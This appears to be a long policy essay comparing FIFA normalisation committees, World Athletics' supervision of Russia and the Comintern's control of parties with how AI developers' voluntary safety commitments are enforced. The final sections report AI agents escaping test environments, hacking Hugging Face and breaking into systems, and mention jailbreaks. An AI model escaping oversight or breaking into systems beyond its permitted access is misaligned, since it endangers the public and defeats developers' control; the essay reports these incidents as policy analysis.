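1. FIFA and the confederation choose the committee's members, and FIFA's Review Committee checks their backgrounds.
2. The committee takes over the federation's daily business, including its offices and bank accounts.
3. It revises the federation's statutes where they conflict with FIFA's.
4. It organises an election and hands over to the winners. FIFA has barred committee members in Pakistan and Nigeria from standing, even if they resign first.

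The committee's authority depends on recognition and money, because FIFA can't send police to remove a federation's leaders. A leadership that FIFA doesn't recognise can't enter teams in international competitions or draw on FIFA's development funds, which are worth several million dollars to each federation every four years. FIFA loses almost nothing by shutting a federation out, since it collects at most $1,000 a year in dues from each one. If the ousted leaders refuse to leave, the Council can suspend the federation immediately, and no other member may then play against its teams. The suspension lapses unless three-quarters of the members at the next Congress confirm it.

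### Trinidad and Tobago, 2020

William Wallace won the presidency of the Trinidad and Tobago Football Association (TTFA) in November 2019 and inherited large debts. FIFA and the regional confederation sent a fact-finding mission with an independent auditor, which reported poor financial management and a real risk of insolvency. FIFA's *Normalisation committee appointed for Trinidad and Tobago* (2020) announced that FIFA's Bureau had decided on 17 March 2020 to replace the leadership. Ten days later FIFA named a committee under the businessman Robert Hadad. FIFA's *Composition of normalisation committee for Trinidad and Tobago confirmed* lists drawing up a plan to repay the debt among its tasks.

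Wallace and his vice-presidents appealed to CAS, the sports tribunal, which asked them to pay the whole advance fee because FIFA had a policy of not paying its share. They said they couldn't afford it, withdrew, and sued FIFA in their country's High Court. They argued that a private association in Zurich couldn't override the 1982 Act of Parliament under which the TTFA existed.

FIFA forbids its members to take such disputes to ordinary courts, but in August Justice Carol Gobin let the case go ahead. She did not expect FIFA to "take its ball and go home" if she placed the Act above FIFA's statutes, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Judge Gobin rules High Court can referee TTFA v FIFA case*. FIFA replied that it would never accept a local court's jurisdiction in the matter. It gave the former leaders until 16 September to drop the case, then extended the deadline to 23 September.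 The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *FIFA suspends TTFA indefinitely* (2020) reports that they decided late on 22 September to withdraw but missed the deadline. FIFA suspended the federation on 24 September, which put its place in the Gold Cup and the World Cup qualifiers at risk.

On 13 October Gobin ruled that the removal was void and that FIFA had acted in bad faith, according to Wired868's *High Court rules for TTFA!* (2020). In *Trinidad court rules against FIFA* (2020), the journalist Nicholson objected that Gobin's judgment never examined the financial facts that had led FIFA to act.

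The Court of Appeal reversed her ruling ten days later. The federation's constitution required it to take appeals against FIFA's decisions to CAS, so the leaders had no right to bring the lawsuit. They had also sent FIFA the court papers by email, which Swiss law doesn't allow. One of the judges, Nolan Bereaux, thought it "highly unreasonable" to demand the full arbitration fee from a nearly bankrupt federation. But FIFA had since offered to pay its share, and he held that the arbitration agreement remained valid (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *TTFA v FIFA what the Court of Appeal found*).

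Wallace and his vice-presidents confirmed their resignations the next day (Mavromati, *Trinidad and Tobago Football Association v. FIFA*, 2020). On 25 October the federation's members voted 33 to 2 to end all court action and recognise FIFA's normalisation committee (Jamaica Gleaner, *TTFA votes to recognise FIFA normalisation committee*, 2020). FIFA then lifted the suspension and left the committee in place.

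The vote is poor evidence that the members thought FIFA was right, since their teams couldn't play abroad until they gave in. No tribunal decided whether the federation's debts justified removing leaders who had been in office for less than four months. FIFA had reason to insist on CAS, because ousted leaders elsewhere could otherwise have looked for a sympathetic judge at home. But a single forum is a fair substitute for national courts only if a poor federation can afford to use it.

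### What the committees achieve

Even members who reach CAS have little chance of reversing a takeover. Van der Steen describes two cases brought by clubs. In the Cameroon case, decided in 2016, the arbitrator let the clubs sue because FIFA's appointees controlled the federation and were unlikely to sue FIFA. In the Uruguay case, decided in 2019, fifteen clubs lost. The arbitrators checked whether FIFA's factual grounds were plausible, whether its aim was legitimate and whether the measure was clearly excessive, but not whether they would have made the same decision. Such rulings tend to come after the committee has changed the statutes or held elections.

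The committees often need much longer than FIFA first allows.

| Federation and year | Reason for the takeover | Time first allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2019 | Rival groups claimed the leadership | Nine months | Elected president in May 2025, after two suspensions |
| Trinidad and Tobago, 2020 | Debt and poor financial management | Two years | Elected president in April 2024 |
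| Namibia, 2022 | Leaders elected under an earlier committee fell out | About a year | Extended by five or six months |
| Maldives, 2024 | Misuse of funds | One year | Handover on time, with many problems unsolved |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Mass resignations | Until 31 May 2027 | Committee at work |

FIFA's normalisation committee for the Pakistan Football Federation had the worst start. FIFA ordered the federation to hand over its premises and bank accounts by 20 September 2019, according to its *Composition of normalisation committee for Pakistan Football Federation confirmed* (2019). In March 2021 a rival group seized the headquarters from the committee, and FIFA suspended the federation for more than a year.

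Three former committee members told van der Steen that they had too little time and only vague instructions. In the Maldives, officials had exchanged FIFA's dollars on the black market, and some staff had gone unpaid for over a year. The committee's five members disagreed about whether to run the whole federation or just its finances, and FIFA cut the committee to three. Ismail Siman, who stayed on, recalled FIFA warning that missing the one-year deadline could lead to suspension, so the committee never asked for an extension. In Curaçao, no election candidate passed the background checks. Bisey Uirab, who chaired Namibia's committee, thought a year was "definitely" too short to change an organisation's habits.

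A FIFA governance manager gave van der Steen a different explanation, that some committee members may have wanted to do more than their mandate allowed. The thesis covers only three committees, and its supervisor, Rolf Tanner, appears to be the same man who leads FIFA's governance team. Still, Namibia needed a second committee soon after its first had held an election. A new election gives a federation lawful leaders, but the old disputes can continue under them.

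Nigeria will be an easier test of the method, because FIFA had no leaders to remove. The federation's president, general secretary and other executive members resigned on 27 August 2026, after the men's team failed to reach the 2026 World Cup and the women's team missed the 2027 one. This disrupted an election planned for 27 September. On 22 October, FIFA decided to appoint a normalisation committee (Naija News' *FIFA Appoints Normalisation Committee To Manage Nigeria's Football* (2026)). On 18 November it named five members, who will run the federation, revise its statutes and hold elections (Naija News' *FIFA Appoints Ebomhe, Enakhena, Amokachi, Three Others To NFF Normalisation Committee* (2026)).

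The chairman, Sampson Ebomhe, ran the federation's 2014 election. In 2025 the National Sports Commission, a government agency, made him vice-chairman of a committee that organised elections in national sports federations, according to Vanguard's *FIFA picks Amokachi, four others to oversee NFF until May 2027* (2026). This experience is useful, but it also shows how hard it is to find qualified people with no ties to the old leadership or the state.

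### When a government claims the same authority

Governments and courts sometimes appoint their own people to run a failing federation. Under its guidelines, FIFA should then suspend the federation until it is independent again, and consider appointing a normalisation committee to run it only if it still can't govern itself. FIFA roughly followed this order in Kuwait. It suspended the country's federation in 2015 over alleged government interference and appointed a committee in January 2018, according to LawInSport's *FIFA’s Normalisation Committees*.

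FIFA acted differently in El Salvador in 2022, after a disciplinary committee of the state sports institute suspended the federation's entire executive and its general secretary. FIFA appointed its own committee to replace them, effectively accepting the vacancies but not the state's right to fill them.

FIFA suspended India's football federation in August 2022, after the country's Supreme Court had put administrators in charge of it. India was due to host the women's under-17 World Cup two months later. The court ended the administrators' mandate within days of the suspension, FIFA lifted the suspension before the end of the month, and India kept the tournament. Kuwait, which had no such event at stake, held out for more than two years.

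The government's claim can be at least as strong as FIFA's. It may be investigating the theft of public money, and its courts are bound by a constitution that FIFA's members never voted on. Van der Steen notes that a rigid ban on outside interference can discourage governments from pursuing corruption and keep existing officials in power. FIFA in effect decides for itself whether the state's interference is "undue", a word it added to the rule in 2016 and has never defined in detail.

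### The Russian athletics federation under supervision

World Athletics, then called the IAAF, supervised the Russian Athletics Federation (RusAF) without appointing anyone to run it. It suspended RusAF in November 2015, after a World Anti-Doping Agency commission found a deeply rooted culture of doping (IAAF, 2019). A taskforce under the Norwegian anti-doping official Rune Andersen checked progress against a list of conditions, while the Russians continued to choose their own leaders.

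Supervisors depend on information from the member they supervise. In 2019 investigators charged senior RusAF officials over forged documents meant to excuse the high jumper Danil Lysenko's failure to meet drug-testing requirements. World Athletics fined RusAF $10 million in March 2020, with half suspended. RusAF missed the deadline for the other $5 million and paid in August, with money from Russia's sports ministry, after World Athletics threatened to expel it.

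New leaders took over the Russian athletics federation (RusAF) at the end of November 2020 and had until 1 March 2021 to produce a credible reform plan. World Athletics sent two experts to work with them, including a former deputy head of Russia's anti-doping agency (Andersen (2020), *Russia Taskforce Report to Council Meeting of 2 December 2020*). Later in March 2021, World Athletics again allowed cleared Russians to compete as neutrals, but no more than ten at any championship for the rest of the year (Andersen (2021), *Russia Taskforce Report to Council Meeting of 18 March 2021*). RusAF could thus regain part of its membership before completing every reform.

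An independent audit eventually found that RusAF had met the plan's requirements, apart from two minor points that it then fixed. World Athletics reinstated it on 23 March 2023 with 35 further conditions, described in Andersen's *Russia Taskforce Report to Council Meeting of 23 March 2023* (2023). RusAF had to pay for three more years of monitoring (World Athletics, 2023). Interfax's *RusAF to be required to comply with 35 conditions* reports that the conditions were also meant to protect RusAF from outside control.

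The process took more than seven years, longer than the FIFA takeovers in the table. But no ousted leadership could claim that foreigners had stolen its office, and the people who made the reforms stayed on to apply them. It is still hard to judge how well the reforms work. On the day World Athletics reinstated RusAF, it kept Russian athletes out of competition because of the war in Ukraine (European Athletics, 2023), so those athletes had less reason to dope and fewer occasions to be caught.

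### The Second International in 1914

One party international came to control its members far more closely than FIFA does, even though party internationals have no competitions to bar members from. It did so in response to the failure of an earlier international.

Socialist and labour parties founded the Second International in Paris in 1889. At its Stuttgart congress in 1907, they pledged to do everything they could to prevent a war and, if one came, to work to end it quickly. Each party could choose the means it thought most effective. Some French delegates wanted to commit everyone to a general strike, but the German Social Democrats, the richest and best organised party, refused because they feared their government would destroy them. A special congress in Basel renewed the pledge in November 1912. The International had a small office in Brussels that could call meetings and circulate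 letters, but it could not make a party do anything.

On 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, party leaders met in Brussels. They brought their next congress forward to 9 August, but by then most of the large European powers were at war. On 3 August the German party's members of parliament voted 78 to 14 in private to support war loans. The next day party discipline required the 14 opponents to vote with their colleagues in public, and they did. French socialists approved their own government's war funding on the same day. Émile Vandervelde, the Belgian who chaired the International's executive, joined his country's government. Socialists in the Serbian and Russian parliaments were exceptions in refusing to support the war.

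The German party could make its own dissenters vote for the war, but the International had no such power over the German party. A rule allowing expulsion would probably have changed little. A party that opposed the war risked a ban, prison for its leaders and the loss of patriotic voters, which were all worse than losing its seat at the International's congresses. Each party also feared acting alone. A strike by German workers alone would have helped the Russian army, and the International could not assure them that Russian workers would strike too. In *Socialism and the Great War* (1972), the historian Georges Haupt also stressed that the leaders misread the crisis and expected it to pass as earlier ones had.

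### The Twenty-one Conditions

Lenin concluded that an international needed real power over its member parties. His Bolsheviks, who had seized power in Russia in 1917, founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in Moscow in 1919. Many socialist parties were interested in joining, and in August 1920 the Comintern's second congress set 21 conditions for them. The conditions below gave the Comintern the most control.

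| Condition | What a party had to do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Remove moderates from all responsible posts |
| 13 | Purge its membership from time to time |
| 15 | Submit its programme to the Comintern for approval |
| 16 | Treat all decisions of the Comintern's congresses and executive as binding |
| 20 | Give at least two-thirds of its leading posts to people who had already favoured joining |
| 21 | Expel members who rejected the conditions in principle |

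The conditions split parties across Europe. At Halle in October 1920, Germany's Independent Social Democrats voted about 237 to 156 to join, and the minority kept the old party going. French socialists voted for membership by roughly three to one at Tours that December, and the minority under Léon Blum walked out. In Italy the majority wanted to join but would not expel the party's moderates at once, so in January 1921 the communists left to found a smaller party of their own. This divided Italian socialists while Mussolini's fascists were attacking them in the streets. The Norwegian Labour Party joined in 1919, left in 1923 because it would not take orders from Moscow, and was leading Norway's government in 1935.

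The Comintern's executive could also overrule a national party about its own leaders. In September 1928 the German party's central committee removed its chairman, Ernst Thälmann, for covering up a colleague's theft of party money. Stalin wanted to keep Thälmann, and within two weeks the Comintern had reinstated him. The next year it removed Jay Lovestone, who led the American party with the support of about nine-tenths of the delegates at its latest convention. Only a few hundred members left with him, and most, like the footballers of Trinidad, stayed with the leadership that the central body recognised.

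### The cost of uniform orders

The Comintern's discipline helped spread bad decisions. In March 1921 its envoy Béla Kun pressed the German communists to start an uprising, although historians disagree about how far Moscow had approved it. The uprising failed, and the party lost a large share of its members. Paul Levi, the party's former leader, published a critique of the plan that Lenin privately admitted was mostly right. The party expelled Levi for breaking discipline, and the Comintern upheld the decision, which showed other members what could happen to them if they reported the centre's mistakes.

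The Comintern's most damaging order came in 1928, when it declared that capitalism was approaching its final crisis and that social democrats were propping it up. Communist parties everywhere had to treat social democrats as a main enemy, and soon called them "social fascists". Some communists in the national parties wanted this policy, but those who thought it unsuited to their country had to follow it anyway. Britain's party shrank from more than 10,000 members in 1926 to about 2,500 in 1930, though the decline had begun before the new policy.

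In Germany the policy divided the two parties with the most reason to fear Hitler. In 1931 the Nazis and other nationalists backed a referendum to bring down the Social Democrats' government in Prussia, the largest German state. The communist leaders at first planned to stay out, but the Comintern told them to support it. The referendum failed. In the election of November 1932, the Social Democrats and communists together won 37% of the vote, to the Nazis' 33%. Hitler became chancellor less than three months later and banned both parties within the year.

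Nobody can know whether a united left would have stopped Hitler, since it would still have lacked a majority. The Social Democrats had their own objections to an alliance, and communists remembered that a government led by Social Democrats had used the troops who murdered Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht in 1919. But the order from Moscow made it nearly impossible for the two parties' leaders to cooperate, and the Comintern did not formally reverse it until the summer of 1935, two and a half years after Hitler took office.

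Some orders mainly served the Soviet state. Under the Comintern's 1920 statutes, the host country's party had five votes on the executive, and each of the other leading parties had one. Moscow also supplied much of the money. After the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August 1939, the Comintern told communists to oppose the war against Hitler as a fight between rival empires. Harry Pollitt, the British party's leader, had just published a pamphlet in favour of fighting, and he lost his post. He got it back in 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and the Comintern reversed its position. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943 to reassure his British and American allies.

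### Obedience and its risks

Central control can be dangerous even when the centre has better judgment than its members. Suppose ten members each have a 30% chance of choosing a disastrous policy. If they decide independently, three will fail on average, and the chance that all ten fail is about six in a million. If they must all follow a centre that is wrong 20% of the time, the average falls to two, but the chance that all ten fail rises to one in five. Members that decide separately can also learn from those that chose well.

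Intervention is therefore safer when it restores a member's ability to govern itself than when it dictates policy. FIFA's committees have a short list of tasks and an end date, and a bad committee in one country does little harm in others. The Comintern's control had no end date, and it told every party whom to treat as an enemy.

FIFA's system still has a conflict of interest. The committee FIFA appoints represents the federation to the outside world, and each federation has one vote when FIFA elects its president, so FIFA's leaders can end up appointing some of their own voters. An independent tribunal could guard against this if it reviewed each takeover within weeks, before the committee had changed the federation's statutes, and if the body advanced the full cost of the case. Extensions of a committee's term need the same scrutiny, because Trinidad's supposedly temporary committee lasted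 about as long as a full presidential term.

In 1951, social democratic parties founded the Socialist International without the Comintern's power to bind its members, so it can't force a mistaken policy on all of them. It is also slow to act against a member in power. The Socialist International kept Tunisia's ruling party as a member through years of repression under President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, and expelled the party in January 2011, three days after he fled the country.

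## How AI developers' shared commitments are enforced today

Frontier AI developers have made several sets of shared safety commitments since 2023. Of the five in the table, only the European Union's Code of Practice is backed by a fine. FIFA can dismiss the managers of a football federation, but no international body has that power over a frontier AI developer.

| Arrangement | Members | Main promise | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
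|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies from several continents | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks are intolerable | Nobody | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's member companies | Share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | No named checker | No published penalty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | Assess and limit severe risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |
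| US testing framework, August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Let the government review certain models before release | A group of federal officials | None made public |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Set up four layers of controls and audits | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it hires | None |

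### Seoul and the Frontier Model Forum

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Each also promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

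Each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. The frameworks setting out these limits were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Researchers who assessed them in late 2025 found 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories. xAI published a draft on time and said it would finish within three months. It missed that deadline, finishing in August, and received some bad publicity for the delay.

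Google's case was harder to judge. It released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish safety details until weeks later. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google, which had described the first version as experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments. It is debatable whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release, and the signatories had given nobody the authority to decide.

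The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (inputs that get around a model's safeguards); threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously. The Forum does not name anyone who checks whether members comply with the agreement, or any penalty for members that don't.

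Members have some reason to share jailbreaks anyway, because one that works on one company's model often works on another's. They have less reason to share bad news about their own models. A company that disclosed that its unreleased model could plan a chemical attack would give competitors and regulators something to use against it. If a company reports nothing, the other members can't tell whether it is hiding a discovery or has made none.

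### The unpublished testing rules

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Leading developers agreed to the system at the White House on 4 August, but the administration does not plan to publish its contents. Nolan (2026) pieced them together from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

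The rules reportedly cover closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. The source of that account said nobody had clearly defined either condition. The June order lets the government keep its method for deciding which models count classified, and gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A developer may hand over a nearly launch-ready model for up to 30 days. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where the developer's own employees would have limited access to it.

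That last rule could matter a great deal because companies use their most advanced models internally before selling them. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has skipped a promised review if they don't know which models the rules cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, raised a similar objection. Nuclear operators' grades are secret too, but their insurer sees them and can raise premiums. Nobody outside the government and a few companies has comparable information about the AI reviews.

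Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that companies might not feel free to refuse the arrangement, which he called a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, although these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

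### The White House Accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
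2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

CNA (2026) reported that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for some of this work. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

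Supporters can point out that six competitors agreed to outside audits about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress would have taken far longer to pass a law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg had an interest in praising an agreement his company had signed, but the libertarian Cato Institute also published a favourable view two weeks after the signing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the White House's voluntary framework with developers "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions unanswered.

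The Accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with outside evaluators. The board committees may be the most useful part. In American companies, shareholders can sometimes sue directors who ignore a central risk. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because they had made no effort to monitor food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people. These suits rarely succeed, but a director who has received an auditor's written warning would find it harder to claim not to have known about the risk.

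Critics object that the signatories face no penalty for a breach. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also leaves open how anyone would establish a breach. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, writes its own minimum standards and has its own directors review whether it complied, so two companies with very different safeguards could both pass.

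The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar fault in its early years, when members assessed themselves. The Accord does better by requiring an outside auditor from the start, but its four layers do not include publishing the results. OpenAI has promised public reports from its outside assessors, as ITPro notes, but if the other signatories keep theirs private, customers and insurers will have little information to act on. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a common standard would at least let outsiders compare them. They also accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

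### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act, a binding law, by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A signatory must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model, and usually let independent outsiders evaluate the model. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

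The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

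Developers that refuse to sign still face this threat. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act applies to both. A company outside the Code has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could escape their commitments by leaving the alliance, but an AI developer would also have to give up its European customers to escape the Act.

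The Act may still miss some important conduct, because its duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. It is unclear whether they cover an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory in California before anyone sells it. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and it will have to show that it is willing to fine American companies whose government objects to European regulation.

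### How well companies have kept their promises

The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. It covers promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The promises fell under eight headings, including outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues turned each heading into specific questions and scored every company on what it had publicly disclosed.

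The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the company had published no evidence of keeping the promise. It doesn't prove that the company's security was poor, since some companies may have kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. Nor does a high score prove that security was good. Wang and colleagues measured disclosure because the commitments gave outsiders nothing else to measure, and they recommend that future agreements require companies to publish verifiable evidence.

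*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, graded 12 of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria were drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, so the shortfall extends beyond the weakest companies.

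Almost no company stated a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, or defined the capabilities that would make it pause development. This is a problem for enforcement as well as for safety, because a company that promises to stop when the risk is unacceptable can keep its promise by accepting more risk. If it promised instead to stop when the risk of a catastrophe in any year exceeded one in 10,000, an auditor could at least dispute its estimate.

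The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unsafe AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies. The experts study public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, they graded eight developers on 35 indicators:

| Developer | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
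| xAI | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D in the Index for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people. The grades depend on the experts' opinions, and the institute's campaigning gives companies an excuse to dismiss them. Still, the Index covers Chinese developers that most American arrangements leave out. Neither the Index nor the other two studies had access to companies' internal information, so all three may have missed breaches that only employees knew about.

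### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can also avoid a breach by rewriting its promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Many people took this promise as unconditional, but the first version already allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a race against a reckless rogue state. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

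Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead.

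Kaplan's argument fits the prisoners' dilemma, since a developer that pauses alone might let a less careful one take the lead. Dropping a promise in advance may also be more honest than breaking it under pressure. But the leading developers are often only months apart, so a pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead may never apply to anyone. Anthropic also changed the policy without needing any other member's agreement, because no other member had rights under it.

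Other developers' policies contain similar exceptions.

| Policy | What the developer may do if a rival relaxes its safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its own requirements, after confirming that the risk has changed and saying so publicly. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Reconsider its measures, since adopting them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
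| Meta, February 2025 | Treat its model as less risky, because a risk counts only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |

These exceptions can lead several companies to weaken their safeguards together. Suppose three developers have safeguards worth 10 points each, and one cuts its own to 4. A second, under a rule like OpenAI's, may go down to 5. The third sees that neither rival has kept to the old standard and also drops to 4. This prospect might deter the first company, which would lose some of its advantage once the others followed. But the others retaliate by developing AI less safely, and much of the harm falls on the public. OpenAI's conditions help limit the decline because the company must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

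### When the law holds a company to its word

A developer's safety promise to other companies may have no legal force, but it can lead to a lawsuit if the developer also makes it to customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against a company for deception if it shows that a statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This would be easy to show if a developer advertised outside safety tests that never took place, but harder if it made only a vague claim to take safety seriously.

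Facebook's experience shows how slow the process can be. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that took effect the next year. It paid the $5 billion penalty in 2019, only after it broke that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so a first serious breach may cost the company very little.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, ties penalties more directly to developers' safety commitments. Since January 2026, developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties,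 with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

These sums are small. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. Companies can still change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge. But the law does stop a company from publishing a strict policy while following a looser one.

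The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework required additional safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could only make an accusation, since SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

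### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than frontier AI, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. He alleges that it actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, those assurances were misleading, even if OpenAI had no legal duty to make them.

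In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing endangers a large part of the public, and that the danger outweighs the social value of the tests. The claim does not depend on a promise, so a company that had never said anything about safety could also face it.

The state attorney general's office also subpoenaed OpenAI, which no association of developers has the power to do. OpenAI then told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These self-reported incidents don't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI otherwise supplied mostly public material, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. So even subpoenas have not yet produced a full list of incidents.

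California is seeking court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalty would be only $400,000. But California courts can also count misleading communications to customers as violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

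OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but that is a weak defence to a claim that it misled people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

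Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026 over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users the product was safe, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT before California filed its case. Those suits mainly concern vulnerable users rather than commitments that developers share, but they rest on the same idea that a safety claim is part of what a company sells.

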